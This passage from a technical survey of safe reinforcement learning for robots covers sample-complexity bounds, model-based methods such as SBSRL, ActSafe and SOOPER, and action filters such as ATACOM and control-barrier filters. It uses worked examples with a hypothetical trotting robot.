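Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same size for the strict case, so for some problems no algorithm can do much better. The second formula is 1 / ((1 − γ)² ζ²) times the first. With γ = 0.99, the trotting robot's threshold is about 2.5 on the discounted scale. Strict feasibility then takes 1,600 times as much data if the safest policy has no cost (ζ = 2.5), and 40,000 times as much if its cost is 2 (ζ = 0.5).

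The extra data pay for a safety margin. To keep estimation errors from pushing the returned policy over the limit, the algorithm aims for a cost of d − Δ instead of d. One way to reach the lower target is to use the best policy in most episodes and the safest one in a fraction w. The safest policy costs d − ζ, so the mixture costs at most

(1 − w)d + w(d − ζ) = d − wζ,

and w = Δ/ζ is enough. With a threshold of 25 and a margin of 5, the robot needs its safest policy in 20% of episodes if that policy costs nothing, but in half of them if it costs 15.

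If each step earns at most 1 and an episode has H steps, the mixture loses at most HΔ/ζ of return. Keeping the loss below ε requires a margin Δ no larger than εζ/H. The algorithm must then estimate costs to within εζ/H instead of ε. Because the data needed grow with the inverse square of the allowed error, the tighter estimate requires (H/ζ)² times as much data. In a discounted problem, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, which gives the factor of 1,600.

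The same dependence on ζ appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which treats continuing tasks without separate episodes. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends ζ to several limits at once. Each policy has a smallest slack across the limits, and ζ is the largest such value that any policy achieves. If the policy that achieves it has a slack of 15 on joint overloads and 2 on body tilt, ζ is 2. Adding a constraint can never increase ζ, and it can increase the number of samples needed for strict feasibility.

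Vaswani and colleagues assume a generative model, which is a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. A physical robot cannot be sampled this way. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* instead covers learning from ordinary episodes. Its bounds are SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, again without constants and logarithms.

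These formulas are a poor guide to how long a particular robot must train. With 100 states, 10 actions, 1,000 steps and ε = 10, the relaxed bound is already ten billion episodes. It covers the hardest problems of that size, including ones where an action's effect changes from one time step to the next. A real robot's movements are far more regular, and a neural network can exploit this, though without the guarantee. The reason for the extra episodes still applies to real robots, since any learner with little slack has to measure the constrained quantity more precisely.

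### Violations while the data come in

None of these bounds guarantees that collecting the data is safe. With a generative model, the algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, including any action that strips a gear. The version that learns from episodes returns a policy that picks one of the K intermediate policies at random. Its expected cost is the average of the intermediate policies' expected costs, so it can meet the threshold even if many of those policies did not.

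The intermediate policies may well exceed the limit early on, because the algorithm subtracts its error bars from its cost estimates to encourage exploration. As data accumulate, the error bars narrow and the safety margin Δ takes over. Leaving aside a term for imperfect optimisation, the bound on the total excess has the form

a√K − ΔK,

where a depends on the size of the problem. With the made-up values a = 100 and Δ = 2, the bound rises to 1,250 after 625 episodes and returns to zero only after 2,500. A robot that stops after 250 episodes has a bound of about 1,080, or 4.3 per episode. The theorem's promise of zero violation does not yet apply to the policy it has at that point.

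The bound on the total excess without cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) also limits the number of unsafe episodes. It grows as K^α for some α below 1. Every episode that exceeds the threshold by at least ε adds at least ε to the total, so at most about K^α/ε episodes can do so. If α were 0.9, ε were 1 and the hidden constant were 1, the bound would allow 144 unsafe episodes out of 250 (58%) and about 250,000 out of a million (25%). Tightening the threshold can make most episodes strictly safe, though still not all.

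*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) also prevents safe steps from offsetting unsafe ones within an episode. It adds up only the amounts by which individual steps exceed the safety limit.

A learner can stay safe in every episode only if it starts with a safe policy, as in the 2021 theory by Liu and colleagues. Their learner's regret (its total shortfall in return) then grows in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes, so quadrupling K halves the average shortfall per episode. If the learner starts without a safe policy, the total violation still stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts, provided that a strictly safe policy exists.

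Such a learner improves faster when its starting policy is safer. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* describes an algorithm by Bura and colleagues (2022) whose regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the threshold and the starting policy's cost. With a threshold of 25, a starting gait that costs 10 leaves a gap of 15, and one that costs 20 leaves a gap of 5. The bound for the costlier gait is three times as large, and the learner needs nine times as many episodes to bring the average loss down to the same level.

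### Trading robot time against margin and return

For the trotting robot, a larger safety margin lowers the return but makes it quicker to confirm that a policy is safe. Take mixtures of the gentle gait, with a return of 400 and a cost of 10, and the fast gait, with a return of 700 and a cost of 40. Each unit of cost is worth 10 units of return. Suppose the policy's true cost is g below the threshold of 25, and the measured average happens to equal the true cost. The one-sided 95% confidence bound then falls below 25 after

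n = (1.645 × s / g)² episodes.

| Margin g | Expected cost | Return | Episodes if s = 15 | Episodes if s = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 540 | 609 | about 15,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 500 | 25 | 609 |
| 15 | 10 | 400 | 3 | 68 |

Five episodes per policy on the trotting robot are enough to confirm that a policy satisfies the constraint only at the largest margin, and only if costs vary little. Even that is doubtful, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that is poor for three episodes. If the standard deviation is 75, all 250 episodes together are too few to confirm that a single policy with a margin of 5 satisfies the constraint.

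The engineer could instead divide the budget into ten policies with 25 episodes each. This would allow a margin of 5 when the standard deviation is 15, but the learner would have far fewer chances to improve the gait than with 50 policies. And if a policy turns out to be unsafe, the robot has already run it for 25 episodes rather than five. A sensible plan might start with a large margin and few episodes per policy, then reduce the margin and use more episodes to check each policy as the gait nears its final form.

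### Stretching the budget with a learned model

A learner can get more out of each real step by learning a model of the robot and also training on the model's predictions. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) combined this idea with CPO in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CMBPO, trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses them to generate short synthetic rollouts from states the robot has actually visited. CPO then updates the policy using a mixture of synthetic and real data.

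The learner relies less on the networks when they disagree more. A synthetic rollout ends when the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. A second limit applies to the average disagreement over the mixture of real and synthetic data, where real data count as zero. If the networks disagree by 0.20 on average over the synthetic data and the second limit is 0.15, at least a quarter of the mixture must be real.

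Zanger and colleagues also bound the error in predicting the next policy's cost. With ε_π for the largest change in the policy and ε_m for the largest error in the model, the error is proportional to

ε_π ε_m + γ/(1 − γ) × (ε_π² + 2 ε_π ε_m).

If the policy does not change, ε_π is zero and the model's errors have no effect, because the prediction starts from the current policy's true cost. If ε_π and ε_m are both 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the expression is about 0.030, compared with 0.010 for a perfect model. Because the worst-case error is three times as large, the policy would have to change more slowly to stay equally safe. The practical algorithm uses averages instead of these worst cases, so it loses the strict guarantee.

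In three simulated running tasks, CMBPO reached returns similar to model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer real steps. The next table shows the total cost each method accumulated before it had a policy that met the constraint and reached a set return. TRPO-Lag adds a multiplier to TRPO, an on-policy method that limits the size of each policy update.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag |
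|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot passing walls | 18,000 | 527,000 | 422,000 | 385,000 |
| Two-legged runner behind a moving object | 58,000 | 100,000 | 515,000 | 223,000 |
| Four-legged robot running in a circle | 107,000 | 2,395,000 | 1,548,000 | 1,576,000 |

Total cost fell in every task, but CMBPO kept to the threshold slightly less well during training than the other safe methods. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates early in training, when the synthetic rollouts are short. In the second task, CMBPO's total cost was 58% of CPO's, so if it used a tenth of the steps, its cost per step was almost six times as high. An engineer worried about gradual wear would still prefer CMBPO, but one who must keep every policy below a fixed cost might not.

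The comparison uses only four training runs for CMBPO and two for each of the other methods. The 2021 paper has no results from a physical robot, and CMBPO did badly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot observes only part of its surroundings. CMBPO also calculates the cost of a predicted state from a known formula. This is easy when the cost depends on the distance to a wall, but a joint's load depends on contact forces, which a model of a walking robot may predict badly.

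Synthetic data also cannot replace the final check on hardware, because even a million synthetic episodes measure only the policy's cost in the model.

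## Learning with a model and a margin for its uncertainty

A policy that looks safe in a learned model can be unsafe on the robot, because the model may be wrong. A learner can allow for this by keeping every model that fits the data and running only policies that meet the safety threshold under all of them. As the learner collects more data, fewer models fit, so it can run more policies.

Suppose four models of the trotting robot fit everything the engineer knows before training. Model B is correct, but nobody knows that yet. The table gives the number of overloaded steps per episode that each model predicts for three gaits. The threshold is 25.

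| Gait | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 6 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Medium | 12 | 22 | 20 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Fast | 14 | 28 | 24 | 32 | 24.5 | 32 |

At first the robot may use only the gentle gait, because model D predicts 30 overloads for the medium one. While it walks, its sensors record how the trunk and joints respond to each command. If the responses differ from model D's predictions by more than noise can explain, the learner discards D. The highest remaining prediction for the medium gait is 22, so the robot may use that gait too. The fast gait stays forbidden because model B predicts 28. A learner that used the average of the four models' predictions would have started with the fast gait, which averages 24.5, and broken the limit.

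A real robot has infinitely many plausible models. The theory usually describes them with a Gaussian process that predicts the robot's next state, with an error bar. Write z for a state and action together, μ_n(z) for the prediction after n episodes, and σ_n(z) for the error bar. The plausible models are the functions f for which, in each coordinate of the state,

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z) for every z.

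The factor β_n sets the width of this band, which narrows where the robot has collected data. The model is well calibrated if the robot's true dynamics lie inside the band everywhere. With J_C(π, f) for the cost that policy π would have if f were the true dynamics, a policy is then safe if

max over plausible f of J_C(π, f) ≤ d.

Computing this maximum would mean searching through every function in the band, which is generally intractable. Practical methods approximate it in different ways.

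### Checking each policy against sampled models

Vignola and colleagues replace the search with a finite sample. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws M functions at random from the Gaussian process before training. Each function is a complete guess at how the robot responds to every action in every state. With enough of them, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ of the truth everywhere. For a state with m coordinates, this has probability at least 1 − δ if

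M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

B is the limit on how far the true dynamics can be from the engineer's prior model, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With the made-up values B = 1, φ(ζ) = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 444 samples for a state with two coordinates and about 66,000 for one with four.

After each episode, the algorithm updates the error bars and clips every sampled function to fit within them. If the true dynamics lie within the error bars, clipping can only move a sample closer to the true dynamics.

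The closest sample may still be wrong by ζ, so the algorithm lowers the threshold by a margin. If one step costs at most 1 and an episode has H steps, the margin is

Δ_ζ = ζ√m × H² / σ_w,

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the random disturbances to the robot's movement. An error of ζ in each coordinate shifts the predicted next state by at most ζ√m. The disturbances blur the difference between the predicted and true states, and the larger they are, the less a shift of that size matters. In the worst case, the shift changes the cost of the whole remaining episode, which is at most H, and this can happen at each of the H steps.

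This worst case is extreme. If 36 numbers describe the trotting robot's state and σ_w is 0.01, a margin of 5 requires ζ to be about 0.000000008. No sample of practical size would contain a model that accurate.

SBSRL also has to make the robot gather useful data. Many algorithms add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, which requires a weight that somebody has to tune. SBSRL uses a constraint instead. With U_n(π) for the sum of the error bars that policy π would meet during an episode, the algorithm chooses each new policy by solving

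maximise J_R(π, μ_n)

subject to J_C(π, f_i) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every sampled model f_i, and U_n(π) ≥ u_n.

If the policy with the highest predicted return already visits enough uncertain states, the last condition has no effect. Otherwise, the robot has to try less familiar behaviour that still stays within the safety limit.

Training stops when no safe policy has an uncertainty of at least u_n. The algorithm then drops the exploration condition and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted return. A policy's predicted return can differ from its true return by at most an amount proportional to U_n(π). Vignola and colleagues use this bound to set u_n so that, once training stops, the prediction for every remaining safe policy is within ε/2 of the truth. The prediction may be up to ε/2 too high for the chosen policy and up to ε/2 too low for the best safe one, so the chosen policy's true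 return is at most ε below the best.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

By the safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the robot runs has an expected cost of at most d, and so does the policy it ends with. With δ = 0.025, this is a 95% guarantee for all of training, however many episodes it takes. The permitted failure probability is split equally between two events: the true dynamics lie outside the band, or the sample contains no sufficiently close model.

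The optimality theorem guarantees that training stops after a finite number of episodes, with a policy whose return is within ε of the best in a restricted set. Halving ε at least quadruples the bound on the number of episodes, which also grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For 1,000-step episodes this factor is 10^18, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of when training ends.

Both theorems assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that the algorithm solves its optimisation problem exactly. The other assumptions are:

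1. The disturbances at each step are independent and normally distributed, with a fixed variance.
2. The engineer has a prior model, and the difference between it and the true dynamics is a function of known smoothness whose size is at most B.
3. At least one starting policy is below d by a fixed amount under every model that B allows.
4. The prior model and the kernel, which sets how strongly the Gaussian process relates one state and action to another, change gradually.
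5. The total information available from observations grows slowly compared with their number.

Safety depends on only the first three assumptions. Vignola and colleagues consider the last two mild, because common kernels satisfy them. The smoothness assumption is harder to accept for a walking robot, whose motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground.

### Safe policies the robot cannot reach

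The optimality theorem's restricted set excludes safe policies that are cut off from the starting ones. Yang and colleagues study how this happens in a simpler setting, where the robot responds to each action the same way every time and no state may break the constraint. Their learner combines measurements with a known limit on how quickly the robot's response can change.

Suppose the trotting robot's body must never tilt more than 15 degrees. The engineer knows that changing the speed by 1 metre per second changes the tilt by at most 20 degrees. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot measures a tilt of 4 degrees. At 1.05 metres per second the tilt can be at most 4 + 20 × 0.55 = 15 degrees, so any speed up to 1.05 is safe to try. If the tilt really rises by 12 degrees per metre per second, the robot measures 10.6 degrees at 1.05, which permits speeds up to 1.27. Measuring again at each new limit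 raises it to 1.36, then 1.39, and gradually towards 1.42, where the tilt reaches 15 degrees.

The process ends there, because the permitted speeds yield no measurements that would permit higher ones. Yang and colleagues call this end point an equilibrium between the uncertain model and the feasible zone, the set of states and actions from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between finding the largest zone that the current model allows and using data from that zone to narrow the model. They prove that the zone never shrinks, the uncertainty never grows, and both converge to the equilibrium. In classic control tasks, the algorithm reached the equilibrium within a few rounds without violating a constraint. Narrowing the model as far as the data allow is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so the practical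 version approximates it.

Now suppose the tilt rises to 17 degrees at 1.6 metres per second, then drops to 10 at 2.0 because the robot starts to bound. Bounding is safe and might earn more reward. But a measurement of 15 degrees at 1.42 metres per second doesn't rule out a tilt of almost 27 at 2.0, so the robot may never try bounding.

The theorem for SBSRL has a similar gap. It compares the final policy only with policies reachable from a safe starting policy through gradual changes that keep the cost at or below d − ξ throughout, where ξ must be larger than ε + Δ_ζ. If every route from trotting to bounding passes through a policy that costs 24, the comparison excludes bounding when ξ is 2 but not when ξ is 0.5. More data and more samples allow a smaller ξ and can open such a route, but not one that passes through a policy that costs 30, because that exceeds d itself.

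The algorithm might still find the bounding gait if the model can predict bounding accurately from trotting data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If an engineer could show in advance that some bounding gait is safe, the gradual changes could start from that gait, which would remove the problem.

### Tests of SBSRL

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. In one, the learner had to swing a pendulum upright without exceeding a limit on its angular speed. In the other, it had to swing up a pole attached to a cart while keeping the cart near the centre. SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and reached a nearly optimal return. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated the constraint in both tasks.

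These tests support the idea of checking several models, but they do not satisfy the conditions of the safety theorem. SBSRL used 30 samples. With the made-up values for a two-coordinate state, that many samples would be guaranteed only an 18% chance of including one close to the truth. The main tests also drew a new random prediction at every time step, which the theory does not cover, instead of following one sampled function through the episode. In a separate comparison, a version closer to the theory also had no violations. A third version, which drew new functions after every episode, had small violations in the cart task. Vignola and colleagues say that the theoretical number of samples is a conservative worst case and that far fewer are enough in practice.

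The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The constraint limited the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions to 15 per episode, which allowed light contact with the tyres. Delays in the motors and the tracking system made the car hard to control, so the learner also used recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. Five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process.

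Learning began with 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about seven minutes at 60 steps per second, under a policy that was safe but not very good. SBSRL then trained on the car for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the starting policy and kept the cost within the limit throughout. The baseline started from the same recorded data, model and critics, but applied the constraint only to the mean of its cost critics' predictions. Its costs during training were higher.

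Both learners started with the same information, so the difference in their results is good evidence that accounting for disagreement between models makes training on hardware safer. Three runs are weaker evidence of how often SBSRL would exceed the limit. The reported costs are also averages over the runs, so a single run could have gone above 15 while the average stayed below.

In five simulated tasks, Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models from recorded data, then trained each one further in five separate runs. SBSRL stayed within its limits in every episode, including in tasks where MBPO, which has no safety margin, exceeded them.

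### Two other ways to set the margin

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) defines the margin by the worst plausible model. Its theory adds a policy to the safe set if it is close enough to a policy already in the set that the known policy's highest plausible cost, plus a bound on how much the change could add, does not exceed d. The theory assumes gradually changing dynamics and costs, normally distributed disturbances, dynamics of known smoothness, and at least one safe starting policy. Under these assumptions, it guarantees that every episode is safe with high probability and that the final policy is nearly the best one reachable from the starting set.

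In ActSafe, the robot first explores for a fixed number of episodes, ignoring the reward and running the safe policies with the highest model uncertainty. It then tries to earn reward. CERL, an earlier method, pursued reward from the start, so it might never expand the safe set enough to include the best policy.

In practice, ActSafe cannot search all plausible models either. For small problems it simulates several trajectories and uses the highest cost. For larger ones it adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost of each step:

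cost used for planning = predicted cost + λ × disagreement between models.

Here λ is a fixed weight on the disagreement, not a Lagrange multiplier. In theory, a large enough weight guarantees that the total is no lower than the true cost, but As and colleagues tune it by experiment.

The ActSafe experiments were all in simulation. On the pendulum task, ActSafe had no violations during exploration, while a version without the margin did, but ActSafe ended with a lower return. In navigation tasks with camera images and a cost limit of 25 per episode, it had much lower costs than LAMBDA and a slightly lower return. Before the limit applied, the learner could collect 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. That is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but it would be 80% of the trotting robot's budget.

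Wendl and colleagues rely more directly on a safe starting policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the robot switch to that policy at any time step. Before each action it calculates

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the safe policy.

If the total is below the threshold, the robot takes the action; otherwise it follows the safe policy. Suppose the trotting robot has overloaded its joints 12 times, the model predicts 6 more overloads if it takes the action and then switches to the gentle gait, and the margin for uncertainty is 4. The total is 22, so the robot continues with the new gait. If it had already overloaded its joints 16 times, the total would be 26 and it would switch to the gentle gait.

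The learner trains its policy inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as a switch to the safe policy would occur. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid switching where it can earn more than the safe policy. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration.

SOOPER makes similar assumptions about smoothness and disturbances, but has a stricter requirement for the starting policy. From every state, that policy's future cost must be no higher than that of the best policy under the constraint. A legged robot's starting policy could easily fail this condition, because a gentle gait that is safe from a standing start may be unable to recover from a fast, leaning stride.

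SOOPER's theoretical penalty is also very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state with seven coordinates, a cost of at most 1 per step, β = 2 and σ_w = 0.1, each unit of uncertainty adds about 7,200 to the cost. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 7.2 at every step, so the robot would hardly ever leave its safe policy.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a race car like the one in the SBSRL experiment, with three tyres in front of the goal. The starting policy came from an imperfect physics simulator. Over five runs, the trained policy earned about twice the starting policy's reward, and the car satisfied the cost constraint throughout learning. The experiment compared the trained policy only with the starting policy, so it does not show how much of the safety came from the uncertainty penalty.

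| Method | Margin in practice | How it explores | Hardware result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | highest simulated cost, or a penalty for disagreement | ignores reward at first | none |
| SOOPER | penalty for uncertainty, and a switch to a safe policy | bonus for uncertain states | race car, five runs, about twice the starting reward, constraint met |
| SBSRL | lower threshold, applied to every sampled model | minimum uncertainty per episode | race car, three runs of 75 episodes, higher reward than at the start, cost below 15 |

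Wendl and colleagues criticise ActSafe because its robot may perform arbitrarily badly while it explores. They prove that SOOPER's average shortfall in return tends to zero. Vignola and colleagues object that a bonus like SOOPER's is sensitive to its weight and can cause too much or too little exploration. On the pendulum task, SBSRL converged faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. But SBSRL also has a setting to tune, u_n. Its theoretical value is hard to estimate, so Vignola and colleagues tune it and keep it fixed. They found that performance was not overly sensitive to u_n, though too high a value stops exploration early.

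### When the error bars are wrong

Gaussian processes have theorems about their error bars, but they scale poorly to large datasets. Fitting an exact one to the trotting robot's 250,000 steps requires a table of 62.5 billion numbers, about 500 gigabytes, and doubling the data multiplies the computing time by eight. Methods for complex robots therefore use several neural networks and treat their disagreement as the error bar, as some methods do with cost critics.

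Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this version of SBSRL is a heuristic to which their theorems do not apply. Nothing ensures that one of the five networks is close to the truth. They justify the method by its experimental results. In the simulated cart task, five networks kept training safe, and using more left a wider margin below the limit but slightly reduced the reward. Wendl and colleagues likewise report that disagreement between networks was a reliable measure of uncertainty in practice.

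All of these methods fail if the error bars are too narrow, just as a margin for cost critics fails when the critics share a mistake. If five networks predict costs of 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 for a gait that actually costs 28, checking each prediction separately doesn't help either, because all five are below the limit of 25. With SBSRL, if the error bars are so narrow that the true dynamics lie outside them, clipping can even make a good sample worse by moving it further from the true dynamics.

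Wear can cause this kind of error. The theorems assume that the robot's dynamics never change, so old data keep narrowing the band around the dynamics the robot had when its gears were new.

All three groups respond that learning should begin with data or a simulator good enough to calibrate the model. As and colleagues tested this by training ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then changing the motor gearing and the damping of the floor. Without ActSafe's uncertainty penalty and cautious optimiser, the learner did not always stay safe after the change. The penalty sometimes reduced the return. As and colleagues conclude that a less faithful simulator requires more pessimism, but the engineer must still judge how wrong the simulator is before the robot moves.

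Resets between episodes are a more practical obstacle. SBSRL alone needs more than 200 resets for three runs of 75 episodes. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are difficult in practice and, like Wendl and colleagues, leave learning without resets to future work.

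## Blocking unsafe actions with known physics, fixed limits and recovery controllers

The trotting robot's data sheet gives the angle at which each joint meets its end stop. An engineer could enter that angle directly, but a learner that trains five neural networks and adds a margin for their disagreement has to infer it from data. Several methods use such knowledge to check each action before it reaches the motors, and they change or replace any action that would break a limit. If the check is correct, the robot respects the limit even under a poor policy.

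Most of these checks enforce a constraint in every state rather than on average, so they suit a limit the robot must never cross, such as an end stop, better than an allowance of 25 overloaded steps per episode.

### Turning every action into a permitted motion

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", redefines the policy's actions rather than rejecting any, so that every possible output corresponds to a permitted motion. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an account by ATACOM's developers, compares this to a point moving over a sphere, which stays on the surface as long as its velocity is tangent to the sphere.

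For a joint at angle q with a limit of q_max, the surface comes from the equation

q − q_max + μ = 0,

where the slack variable μ is the distance left before the limit. ATACOM lets μ change only at a rate proportional to α(μ), a function that is zero when μ is zero. If the policy commands the joint's speed directly, this works out as

actual speed = commanded speed × α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²).

With α(μ) = 10μ, a joint commanded to move towards its limit at 1 radian per second moves at 0.98 radians per second when it is 0.5 radians away, 0.71 at 0.1 radians and 0.10 at 0.01 radians. It keeps slowing down and never reaches the limit.

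The full controller has two more terms. One compensates for movement that happens without any command, such as an obstacle coming closer. The other pulls the robot back if it has crossed a limit, which can happen because the robot drifts off the surface between commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) calls this correction necessary whenever control runs in discrete time steps. Robohub says violations cannot be zero for the same reason, though faster control can make them arbitrarily small.

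Unlike most methods that learn a model, ATACOM needs no safe starting policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) instead assume a model of how commands move the robot and a smooth formula for every limit. Where the robot touches several limits at once, it must also have at least as many independent controls as limits. Liu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a robot that starts within its limits stays there, and bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations.

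In one of their simulations, a robot succeeded less often when some of this knowledge was missing. A hand-written controller steered it toward a target among ten obstacles that moved in circles at up to the robot's own top speed. The robot succeeded in 90% of 1,000 episodes when it had exact obstacle velocities, 64% when it used velocities estimated from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Some failures may have been runs that took too long, but even with exact velocities the robot sometimes had no action left that avoided every obstacle.

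### Fine-tuning on an air-hockey robot

The main hardware test used a seven-joint KUKA arm that had to hit a puck into the opponent's goal. In the simulated version of the task, 21 limits covered the joint angles, the mallet's height, the table's edges, and the height of the elbow and shoulder. With an accurate model, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of simulated training episodes. When the model overestimated the motors' speed, violations became more frequent because the motors could not carry out ATACOM's corrections.

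The policy scored in 87% of its attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table. Liu and colleagues then trained it on the real arm for another 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each episode. Every 500 episodes, they tested the policy on 100 shots. By the end it scored 71% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional planner, although the planner hit the puck harder.

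After the first 500 episodes, the policy was worse than before fine-tuning because the reward critic had learned its values in simulation and had to relearn them. The largest violation in the tests still stayed close to zero throughout. This supports the idea behind such checks, since a bad update reduced the number of goals without making the robot less safe. However, the published violations come from the test episodes, so they are weaker evidence about the 3,000 training episodes, in which the arm was also exploring.

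The experiment also doesn't show that a robot could learn the task from scratch this way. Liu and colleagues estimate that full training on the arm would take more than 100 hours, so they started from a policy trained in simulation.

### Slowing only the approach

As a side effect, ATACOM's speed formula also slows a joint that is moving away from a limit. A joint 0.01 radians from its stop starts moving away at a tenth of the commanded speed. At a command of 1 radian per second, it takes about 0.25 seconds to get 0.1 radians from the stop, compared with 0.09 seconds for an unrestricted joint. A learner that gets close to a limit therefore tends to stay and collect most of its data there.

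*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect. Before each action, the method calculates whether the action would bring the robot closer to each limit. If not, it temporarily switches that limit off, which is equivalent to setting α(μ) to a very large value, and the joint retreats at nearly full speed. With a perfect model, the guarantee does not change, because the method alters only motions away from the limit.

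Magliano and colleagues tested this on simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, with 15 training runs each. The new version learned faster than ATACOM in every task and usually ended with a better policy. Its violations were similar or lower overall but higher early in training, though all the versions stayed close to zero. The early violations hardly matter in simulation, but on a physical robot they would come when the policy is least predictable. The paper leaves learning on real hardware to future work.

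Limits need not slow learning. Magliano and colleagues report no results for the same algorithm without constraints on the full air-hockey task because it could not learn it. A robot that cannot drive its mallet into the table spends more time near the puck.

### A barrier on acceleration

A control-barrier filter leaves the policy's action alone unless the action breaks an inequality. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026), the inequality for a joint approaching its upper limit is, in its simplest form,

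acceleration ≤ (λ²/4) × distance to the limit − λ × speed.

Here λ sets how late the joint may brake. With λ = 20 per second, a joint moving at 1 radian per second may accelerate at up to 10 radians per second squared when the limit is 0.3 radians away. At the same speed but 0.1 radians away, the right-hand side is −10, so the joint must decelerate by at least 10 radians per second squared. If it does, its speed and its distance to the limit shrink together and it never crosses the limit.

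A joint moving at 2 radians per second within 0.1 radians of its limit is already too fast for this inequality to guarantee anything. The filter therefore has to act from the start of the movement. It also has to respect torque limits, and the motors may be too weak to brake as hard as the inequality requires.

The robot has one such inequality for each joint and each pair of body parts that might collide. At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceleration that satisfies all the inequalities and stays as close as possible to the policy's command. It can measure closeness in terms of either torque or the resulting acceleration. The whole calculation took about a third of a millisecond on the humanoid.

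Muraccioli and colleagues tested the filter on two physical robots, but both ran policies that were already trained and learned nothing during the tests. The first was a seven-joint arm whose policy did not account for safety limits. In ordinary use, the filter changed the arm's path no more than the path already varied between repetitions. From an unfamiliar starting pose, the unfiltered policy ran a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filtered policy stayed within the limits.

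The second robot was a 19-joint humanoid whose walking policy was trained with a safe-learning method that randomly ends training episodes after a violation. The table shows violations per second on the real robot, measured over runs of about a minute.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torque | Filter, closest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
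| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version cut total violations by 92%, but almost all of that reduction was in torque violations, where capping the command would have worked as well. Violations of the speed limit fell by about a quarter with one version and rose with the other. The filter removed every violation in simulation, so those that remained on the real robot probably come from differences between it and the model. The humanoid's official model was more than 8 kg off its real mass, and the researchers could correct this only approximately. They also suspect that a delay in estimating the force when a foot hits the ground contributed.

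By the inequality, if the model is wrong about a joint's acceleration by up to 5 radians per second squared, the joint can pass its limit by up to 5 / (λ²/4), which is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, when λ = 20. An engineer who knows the size of the error can therefore set the controller's limit about 3 degrees before the real one.

The filter protects the joints but doesn't keep the robot upright. In a simulated test with an aggressive speed command, the unfiltered policy always broke a limit or made body parts collide, after a median of 2.6 seconds. The filtered robot broke no limit, but it fell over in every run after about 3 seconds. On simulated rough ground, sometimes no action satisfied all the inequalities. The controller then either damped the joints or went back to the policy's own command with capped torque, and its guarantee no longer held in either case.

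Muraccioli and colleagues keep the filter out of training partly because it might restrict exploration too much at the start. Other researchers have trained with barrier filters in simulation. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues found ATACOM safer than a barrier filter over the whole of training in a quadrotor task with random disturbances, but they developed ATACOM themselves.

### Handing over to a recovery controller

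A fall is hard to express as a limit on one joint, because by the time any joint reaches its limit the robot may be unable to recover. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used a second controller instead. While the robot is stable, the learner's policy chooses the steps. When the robot enters a set of warning states, a recovery controller takes over and tries to bring it to a balanced stop.

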